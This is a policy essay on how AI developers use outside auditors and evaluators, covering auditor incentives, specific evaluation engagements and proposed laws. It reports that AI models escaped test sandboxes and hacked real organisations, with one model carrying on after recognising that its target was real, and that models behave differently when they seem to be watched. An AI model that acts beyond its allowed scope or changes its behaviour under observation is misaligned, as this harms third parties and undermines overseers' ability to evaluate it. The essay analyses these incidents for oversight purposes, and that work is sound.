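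Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for damages. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it was not buying enough approved silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. However, the notified body had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court left damages to national law.

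National courts then ruled differently on the certifier's liability. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, but in another PIP case in 2020 it accepted that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients. In France, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate victims in 2013. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, but France's highest court overturned the appeal ruling in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it had done what the law required and that PIP had deceived it.

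PIP's fraud is weaker evidence about the effect of payment than the Gujarat experiment, because the certifier may have been fooled rather than lenient. But payment could still have mattered, because the law did not require certifiers to test samples or search invoices, and one that did so voluntarily would have cost more than its competitors and annoyed its clients. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021, now requires notified bodies to carry out a surprise audit at least once every five years.

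A scheduled visit would also be a poor check on a dishonest AI developer. The developer could prepare test records that omit the runs that went badly, and an auditor who read only those records would find nothing wrong.

### When reputation keeps inspectors honest

An inspector's reputation can be worth more to it than any single client. If banks and investors stop trusting an accounting firm, its signature becomes worthless to every company it audits. Inspectors may also care about doing good work, and many belong to professions that can expel them for dishonesty. Common standards also help honest inspectors keep clients, because a client gains little by leaving if every other inspector must apply the same rules.

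An inspector who returns each year learns where to look and which explanations to doubt. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors might need assignments of more than a year because learning a client's books takes time. But the longer the relationship is likely to last, the more the inspector loses if it ends.

A simple calculation shows when reputation should be strong enough. Suppose an inspector has *n* equally valuable clients. If it writes a harsh report about one, it will lose that client. If it writes a false report, it will keep that client unless someone exposes it, which happens with probability *d*, and then it will lose all *n*. Honesty costs one client and lying costs an expected *d* × *n*, so honesty pays when

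*d* × *n* > 1.

An inspector with 40 clients has reason to be honest if the chance of exposure is above 2.5 per cent. With four clients, the chance has to be above 25 per cent. These thresholds are lower if some clients would stay after a harsh report.

Reputation also works better when the client wants the truth. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association became the first TÜV, the type of inspection body that TÜV Rheinland is also named after. A factory owner had good reason to want an honest boiler inspector, since an explosion would wreck his own factory. The owner of a polluting car in New York breathes very little of the extra pollution and mainly wants the car to pass.

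This difference also helps explain why research findings on competition conflict. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarises a study of companies in general, which found that competition deterred misconduct. Companies that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterwards, but the effect was significant only where they faced competitive pressure. Firms under such pressure also tended to spend more on safety and had lower injury rates. Customers can punish misconduct they dislike by leaving, but those who benefit from a lenient inspection will leave a strict inspector.

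Thanassoulis's *Competition and Misconduct* (2022) shows in a theoretical model that even markets with many small firms need not be vulnerable to misconduct, for example if firms respond to new competitors by serving a niche. A strict inspector's niche could be companies that want to impress sceptical insurers or investors. There is a little evidence of such demand even in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

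The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 shows the limits of reputation as a safeguard. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from the company and approved accounts that hid its true condition. Enron supplied less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had far more to lose than to gain. But the partners who handled the account depended on Enron much more than the firm did. Andersen effectively went out of business the following year, but that punishment came too late to help Enron's employees and shareholders.

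The evidence supports relying on reputation when people who use the reports suffer from errors, errors come to light soon, and no client is too important to lose. A clear measurement can also make up for weaker incentives. In New York, mechanics could more easily manipulate the test for cars built before 2001, because the rules let those cars pass with two of their computer's self-checks incomplete but allowed newer cars only one. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars but had almost no effect on the newer ones.

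### What is different about AI

An AI auditor will have few clients, because only the largest developers would have to hire one. A specialist auditor might depend on one of them for a quarter of its income. Koivula and Tlaie warn that many assessment organisations are already small enough to be vulnerable to such dependence. Auditors' staff may also hope to work for the developers, just as regulators sometimes take jobs at the companies they used to supervise.

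The shortage of qualified auditors could at first make it easier for them to be strict. If the law requires an audit and only two firms can do the work, a developer can't easily dismiss a strict one. Duflo and colleagues also think a concentrated market gives auditors better incentives, but they add that, judging by recent American history, this is not enough without regulatory oversight. The shortage would also make a regulator reluctant to ban a bad auditor, since there might be nobody to replace it, and would leave few people to check the auditor's work.

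Those checks would be much harder for AI than in Gujarat, where a college could return to the same chimney, repeat the measurement and compare the two figures. AI testers have no agreed way to measure whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Two honest teams could ask different questions and disagree, so a discrepancy would not prove that either had been lenient. A developer could then choose an auditor whose methods tend to produce reassuring answers, and it would be hard to show that the choice was improper.

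AI systems also change quickly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. If a second team arrived ten days after the first, as the colleges often did in Gujarat, it might test a different version of the system. The developer would have to preserve the original version for the comparison to be fair. Developers can already influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their private information, so they have ways to get a better report without changing auditors.

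Mistakes may also take a long time to surface. A bad boiler inspection could lead to an explosion within months, but a catastrophic weakness missed by an AI auditor could go unexploited for years, or forever. This delay makes *d* small in the calculation above, and the small number of developers keeps *n* small. If the chance of exposure were 5 per cent and the auditor had four clients, it would lose an expected 0.2 clients by filing a false report and one client by filing an honest one.

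The people doing the work may also have a direct financial interest. Many people with the right skills have worked for AI developers, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that they may still hold shares they cannot yet sell. As an invented example, suppose a tester holds $2 million of a developer's shares, and a report that delays a new model would reduce their value by 5 per cent. Writing that report would cost the tester $100,000, even if someone other than the developer had chosen and paid the testing firm.

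## What has happened when AI developers hired outsiders to test their models?

AI developers have brought in outside testers for years, usually under private contracts. According to Brundage and colleagues, the public rarely sees the terms. In 2026 several testers published their terms, and a series of accidents led developers to explain how they had divided the work with one of their contractors.

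### How an engagement works

The developer usually picks the outsider and decides which models and documents it may see. One of the most active evaluators is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though developers give it free access to their models.

In early 2026 METR spent four weeks assessing the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw "chains of thought", the text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR added that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Readers have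 to trust METR's judgment on this, but they know that it checked whether the redactions mattered.

A second engagement involved documents more than models. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR assessed the section of an Anthropic risk report about the danger that Anthropic's models could automate AI research. METR's evidence included five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR was mostly judging an argument that Anthropic had built from its own evidence, so the reviewers could find a weak step in the reasoning more easily than a missing fact.

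Commercial testing can move much faster. Irregular, a startup in Tel Aviv, builds simulated computer networks and has developers' models try to break into them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a typical job as thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours, on the model due for release and at least one other for comparison. Anthropic says such partners provide independent assessments, but they also act as contractors, creating and helping to run part of the developer's own testing.

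### The Irregular incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents.

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reports that in six of 141,006 runs, a Claude model reached the internet from a test by the outside firm Irregular and broke into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. In each test, the model had to find a piece of information hidden on another machine. In the most serious case, it extracted passwords and other credentials from a real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

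Both companies contributed to the failure. Irregular built the test environment, which had a working internet connection. For one scenario, it invented a target company whose name matched a real website. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look. Anthropic had left off the filters and monitoring it applies to public versions of its models because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

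Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew the connection was open. Irregular stresses that Claude's instructions listed the internal addresses where it should find its target, and that nobody told it to go elsewhere. Anthropic concedes that Claude probably would not have gone online at all if the prompt had specified which systems were off limits.

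The earliest incident happened in April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. Irregular explains that models strayed in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security software was little help because it flags most of what a model is supposed to do in such a test. Monitoring these tests was hard, but that doesn't fully excuse either company, because Anthropic's staff found suspicious transcripts on 23 July, the first day they looked, and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

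Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. Four days later it informed Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two, and neither had detected the intrusion. Irregular says it also made sure the affected parties were notified, but gives no dates.

Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a promise to make repairs, not an admission of legal fault, since the company also listed checks that its partner could have made. It promised to monitor test transcripts continuously and examine its vendors more rigorously. Irregular first responded publicly by praising Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency", according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It later attributed the choice of name to a human oversight, and promised to recheck invented names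 before each run and agree every test's set-up with its customers in writing.

Irregular did not name those customers. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts thought Irregular's account left key questions unanswered, and that the company did not give the total number of incidents.

OpenAI and Meta also said that their models had reached the public internet during Irregular's tests, bringing the number of affected developers to at least three. Both blamed a misconfigured environment, and OpenAI attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'*. Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that, when asked whether the flaw had affected any other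 clients, Irregular said that its investigation was continuing and declined to give details.

Irregular says that one scenario accounts for the main incident at several customers. By reusing the scenario, Irregular carried one mistake into competing laboratories.

### Did the responsibility move with the work?

Anthropic contracted out part of the test but bore nearly all the consequences. It had to halt its evaluations, find the organisations that had been breached and explain the breaches to the public. Whether those organisations could recover their losses from Anthropic, Irregular or both would depend on the rules about contractors.

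Fixing the model's behaviour also remained the job of Anthropic, which had trained it. In all four runs of the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but carried on. A newer research model stopped once it found evidence that it had left the exercise. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, and warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. Irregular goes further, saying the main incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model. But only Anthropic could make Opus 4.7 more likely to stop when it recognised a real target, because no change to Irregular's network would do so.

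The same conclusion applies less strongly to OpenAI and Meta. Both had to answer publicly for what their models did, but both said a contractor's configuration was the cause. That may be accurate, but a misconfiguration explains only how a model got online, not why it attacked what it found there.

OpenAI also faces the clearest official consequence, a lawsuit that California filed in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit is an imperfect test of who answers for a contractor, because the models in that breach escaped through a software flaw rather than a connection someone had left open by mistake.

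### What outsiders added

OpenAI's work with outside evaluators included an investigation after the Hugging Face breach, according to ITPro. An outsider needs the developer's records for this kind of investigation, because the victim's logs would record the intrusion but not the models' reasoning.

METR's work on Anthropic shows how an outsider can correct a developer's public account. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied the company's internal data and interviewed staff. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup.

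METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one and with other unpublished data. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for a slower pace, though investors in the company's planned stock-market listing may have minded it less.

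Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up. The second reason is a genuine safety concern, but both reasons favour secrecy, and readers outside the company can't tell which one led to any particular redaction.

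### Evaluators inside the company

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with a right to publish and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. Anthropic and OpenAI later signed the White House accord.

Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic also voluntarily promised to retain responsibility, writing that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility".

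Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that an evaluator needs, among other things, to be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company. Anthropic also wants evaluators not to depend on it financially. Accenture serves businesses and governments in many industries, so it probably depends on Anthropic less than a small testing firm would, but the team doing the work could still come to care about keeping the account.

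Under the arrangement announced in October, METR has the deepest access of any evaluator at Anthropic. Six METR employees received company computers, desks and access to internal systems. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds the design of its models because evaluators may also work for competitors, though it says it will generally try to share design details when there is a strong enough reason. METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on separate projects.

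These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. It now offers three levels of access, with METR at the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at the lowest.

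OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out many of the conditions. The table compares these conditions with those of two of the arrangements at Anthropic.

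| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** (six people) | Roughly what the company's risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, without a veto. Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| **SecureBio at Anthropic** | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
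| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** (six people, four months) | Code, data and models relevant to agreed questions, and staff whom OpenAI has authorised | Two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be cut, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** (six weeks from early December) | A handful of models and selected evaluations. OpenAI decides on any request for more | Its report, after OpenAI has had a chance to request redactions, but no results about models used only inside the company |

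The last restriction is serious because Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and the public will learn nothing about the results. But a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will receive the full findings. Transluce takes no payment for the work, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce has also promised to report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

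Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a manager had cut short a worrying test, for example, Apollo could search for records of the decision. If it found none and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

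Several AI safety researchers thought the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

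Transluce supports the critics' main point by describing its own access as not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but reaches the same conclusion about the promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's own description supports him, since it identifies the main readers of Goodfire's findings as OpenAI researchers who want to improve their models. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but it gives a regulator little evidence of whether the company's claims are true.

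By late November 2026, then, Anthropic had largely done what it promised with one evaluator, while OpenAI had begun a set of narrower pilots.

### Can auditors keep pace with the models?

Sceptics doubt that any outside team can keep up with companies that move this quickly. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says of METR's six evaluators that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Krell points out that those examiners work in teams, rotate, and draw on decades of experience. He expects METR's six to spend most of their time reading and to leave some areas unexamined.

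Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he also says that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he worries that auditors who have a desk in the building and drink with the staff on Fridays may find it hard to criticise their friends. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may discourage assessors from seeking a job at the company but can't do much to stop them from becoming friends with its staff.

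Models are also becoming harder to test. Transluce found that frontier models behave slightly differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to, and give more cautious answers to people they take for AI company employees. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer ones no longer do. Chiodo wants auditors to sample what a model does when it has no sign of being watched. Steinhardt answers that such samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems.

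Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators should start earlier, because the Hugging Face incident arose long before the model was finished and tests on the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo wants to do embedded work itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its account of when the incident arose is hard to dispute. An evaluator who follows a model through training also has months to test it instead of days. Apollo adds in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they have too few resources or if the company gives their findings little weight in its decisions.

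Brundage and colleagues instead propose making an audit an ongoing process rather than a single report. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one stopped being true. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, at regular intervals. They would do an extra review after a new release or a serious incident, and software would monitor the parts that change from day to day.

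Under such a scheme, a finding that a test environment was sealed might be based on a list of its network connections and expire whenever the list changed. An auditor could then notice a new connection without rereading 141,006 transcripts. The scheme would not have helped with an environment that was open from the start and that both companies believed was sealed, unless someone had tested the connection before recording the environment as sealed.

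The proposal also needs software that can distinguish permitted actions from dangerous ones. According to Irregular, the industry's current tools for monitoring test logs are not good enough, and the company is having people do a larger share of the work by hand. At least for cybersecurity tests, auditors will need more staff before automation can reduce the number they need.

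## Which safeguards are proposed for duties that can be contracted out?

Contracted-out safety work can fail because the developer picks a lenient verifier, or because the verifier needs the developer's money or has too little information. A verifier may also do poor work without anyone noticing, and a developer that relies on outsiders may lose the skill to judge their work. Legislators, researchers and advocacy groups have proposed remedies for most of these failures.

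### Choosing the verifier

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan that would let a developer choose some but not all of its verifiers. The plan would cover companies that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It sorts the dangers into five domains: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. How a developer is examined in each domain could change in three phases.

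| Phase | Who examines the developer |
|---|---|
| One | Government examiners |
| Two | Government examiners, and an accredited verifier chosen by the developer |
| Three | One accredited verifier chosen by the developer, and one assigned by the government |

Private verifiers would take on work in a domain only after the regulator had certified, against fixed criteria, that enough of them could do it. The government would still conduct some examinations in every phase, partly so that its staff could reproduce a verifier's work.

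A developer would gain less from picking a lenient verifier if a second one examined the same tests. If their findings differed markedly, there would be a review and possibly a further examination, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. Because AI testers lack agreed measurements, the reviewers would have to work out whether the difference came from leniency or from method. Comparing findings would also not reveal a problem that both verifiers had missed. The Gujarat experiment gives some support to assigning auditors, although it changed their pay and supervision at the same time.

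Under ARI's proposal, private verifiers would judge only whether a developer follows its framework. The government would always decide whether the framework is good enough, because that judgment also shapes the next set of safety standards. The FRONTIER Act instead leaves that decision to an independent verification organization (IVO) that the developer picks from a list of licensed firms.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, defends that choice. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. He argues that competition would reward good verifiers, since no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. Developers do have reason to avoid incompetence, but careful work takes time and costs money, so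 their preference for fast, inexpensive verifiers could favour a firm that asks fewer questions. King's other safeguard, the threat of losing a licence, would have to offset this incentive.

The main practical objection to a second verifier is a shortage of people to do the work. ARI's third phase would require ten examinations of each developer per cycle, two in each of five domains, or 50 for five developers. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the nonprofits and government institutes specialising in this work had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

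ARI designed its plan to work even if a private market never develops, and it asks for special hiring powers and dedicated funding for the government's examiners. But the government would recruit from the same small pool of qualified people. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and graduate students to do some audit work, which could enlarge that pool.

### Paying the verifier

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. As an illustration, they propose a contribution of 0.05 per cent of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the largest companies, whose capital spending they put at $19 billion to $100 billion, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million each. They compare this with what large listed companies pay for financial audits.

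An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set entry requirements for assessors and move them to a different company after a fixed period. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

An assessor paid this way would not lose its fee by writing a harsh report, but the fund could still depend on the developers. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, provide the initial money. A company that disliked the fund's assessors could stop contributing unless a levy made contributions compulsory.

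ARI would route all fees through a fund run by the regulator. This would prevent a developer from withholding payment, but the developer would still choose one of its verifiers and could choose another later. ARI would therefore also limit the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from any one developer.

Financial regulators in some settings treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. An AI auditor whose clients all paid equal fees would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 per cent, and there may not be seven developers large enough to need an auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may require a higher limit, or auditors that also have clients elsewhere. ARI would adjust its limit to the size of the market. A high limit would let specialist firms survive, but also let each depend heavily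 on a few developers.

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, bars developers from linking a compliance auditor's pay to the results. Its section on IVOs contains no such ban, even though IVOs' judgment matters more. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must write rules on conflicts of interest and funding for IVOs, and those rules could include a ban. A bonus for a favourable assessment would probably also put the IVO's licence at risk. Congress could remove the doubt by applying the auditors' rule to IVOs.

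Another option is to have insurers pay, since an insurer that expects to cover an accident wants an accurate report. But its interest ends at the policy limit, because an insurer that owes at most $500 million loses no more from a $10 billion disaster than from a $500 million one. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that AI accidents could be global, which makes them harder to insure than car crashes. Brundage and colleagues regard insurers and regulators as promising payers but recommend no model yet, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

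Whoever pays, the cost is larger relative to a smaller company's spending. If each examination in ARI's third phase cost $1 million (an invented figure), ten would cost a developer at the $100 million threshold a tenth of its annual training budget. The same $10 million would be 0.1 per cent of the $10 billion that a company must spend over three years before the FRONTIER Act requires it to hire an IVO. ARI's lower threshold covers more of the companies that could build a dangerous model, but also increases the risk that a smaller company will buy the cheapest examination available.

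### Ties between verifier and developer

California has turned several auditor independence rules into law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not examine a company if the auditor has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Mondaq adds that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit.

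The rule on earlier work matters most where firms both build tests and judge them. Under it, a firm that designed a developer's test for biological risks could not also audit whether the test was sound. Without the rule, the firm would have to criticise its own product to report a problem.

The legislature weakened the rule on auditors going to work for the companies they audit. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could apply to the developer days after signing the report, so the hope of a job could still influence what the report says.

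From 2029, auditors must register with the state before selling or conducting audits covered by AB 1405. To register, they must submit their certifications and procedures, but they need not pass a test of skill. California's separate, voluntary IVO status requires evidence of expertise. Registration still has some value because members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. The law also protects whistleblowers at audit firms.

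AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it may not cover a firm that only tests what a model can do. The voluntary AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum terms for contracts between evaluators and developers, is better suited to that work. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, RAND and five other groups founded in December 2025.

As Brundage and colleagues describe it, the AEF-1 standard rules out pay that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also covers disclosure of who did the evaluation, its scope, and any limits on access or publication, so a reader could tell a week of restricted testing from three months of full access. When evaluators insist on the same terms, a developer also has a harder time playing them off against each other. But the standard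 does not bind a developer that hires an evaluator who doesn't insist on those terms.

Brundage and colleagues would go further than either set of rules. They want public registers of auditors' interests, a strict separation between auditing and consulting, and cooling-off periods for people moving in both directions. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, and other team members would have to disclose theirs.

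They concede that strict rules could exclude many of the few qualified people. So a recent employee of the developer might work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit. A respectable lead auditor could then become a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings may help, and they cite research finding that signatures improved financial audits.

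### Seeing enough, and telling the regulator

Even an independent verifier can miss a hazard if the developer controls what it sees. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could request unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff. The developer could impose only reasonable security rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on its work.

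A verifier can disclose a limit only if it knows about it, and it may not learn that a developer has left an alarming test out of its records, since the developer has not refused any request. For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to sample logs at random, compare public documents with private ones, and account for the computing power a company has used, which could expose models it had not mentioned. They also propose rewards for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without good reason, they want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can, so that the company gains less by refusing than it does when the auditor only records the refusal in a footnote.

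Giving verifiers greater access increases the risk of leaks, particularly when one verifier works for several competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored computers, work on the developer's premises, and "clean teams" that see confidential material but take no part in decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict. Another safeguard is a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer chip that can hide the evaluator's questions from the developer and the developer's model from the evaluator. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

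Security rules can also make an assessment harder to check. If an assessor is not allowed to copy anything, a second assessor cannot easily examine the evidence behind the first one's report. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this by requiring both the developer and the IVO to keep the full report and its supporting material for at least five years. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could ask to see these records.

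An IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could redact only the public version. The developer would have to describe and justify what it removed. If federal or state officials thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it.

The IVO would have to send a seven-day supplemental report if a favourable finding no longer held, if its recommended fixes would no longer be enough, or if the developer's earlier response had become inaccurate or misleading.

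This rule has two weaknesses. The seven days run from the IVO's determination, so a slow investigation delays the report without breaking the deadline. The bill also does not expressly require the developer to tell its IVO when a model changes. The IVO has a right to information on request, but it may not know what to request. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies tell their auditors about upcoming changes, and the Under Secretary could make that a requirement.

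### Checking the verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for an IVO licence would submit a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it would keep up with new technology. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts could advise on particular risks.

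The bill would also require the Under Secretary's rules to set out when an IVO must lose its licence. The grounds include a misleading plan, failure to follow the plan, loss of independence and obsolete methods. They also include cases where a verified model falls short, unless the developer ignored the IVO's adequate advice.

That last ground gives an IVO a strong reason to look for hazards, but it may also encourage defensive reports. An IVO can protect itself by recommending a remedy for every conceivable weakness, and a developer that receives 200 recommendations may struggle to identify the few that matter.

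A worse problem arises when an IVO discovers its own mistake. Suppose it approved a model in March and realises in June that it overlooked a serious danger. The bill requires a supplemental report, but that report would be evidence that the original assessment was deficient, and the exception does not cover failures caused by a deficient assessment. The IVO could therefore lose its licence for reporting its mistake. The bill should let the Under Secretary spare an IVO that promptly corrects a good-faith error. ARI's blueprint gives developers similar protection when they correct errors in their filings.

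The Under Secretary could also use extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings or to check changes after an incident. In Gujarat, unannounced repeat measurements were part of the system that made auditors more honest. However, the FRONTIER Act does not require a regular sample of repeats or require a different IVO to do them, and an IVO that repeats its own assessment may well make the same mistake again.

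The regulator also needs enough skill to interpret two conflicting reports. King notes that an earlier draft of the legislation would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre. The FRONTIER Act does not give CAISI a role, but King still wants Congress to invest heavily in it so that it can supply shared methods to industry and the government.

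A shortage of qualified firms would also weaken the threat of losing a licence, and the bill assigns no government team to take over from a firm that loses its licence. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, so Congress would at least learn of a shortage. ARI's permanent government examiners are a better remedy, because the regulator could then remove a bad verifier without suspending the examinations.

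Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The US Congress created the PCAOB, a nonprofit, after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI body would write standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. As a private body, it could pay more than a government agency and so compete better for scarce experts. Brundage and colleagues also point to FINRA, which regulates brokerage firms under government supervision and is funded by them.

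The two models carry different risks of *capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A body like FINRA depends on its members for money and expertise. Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside both AI and auditing a significant share of board seats and fund the body from varied sources. ARI rejects any self-governing guild of verifiers. Its verifiers could not make rules or interpret standards, and the regulator would inspect them much as the PCAOB inspects accountants.

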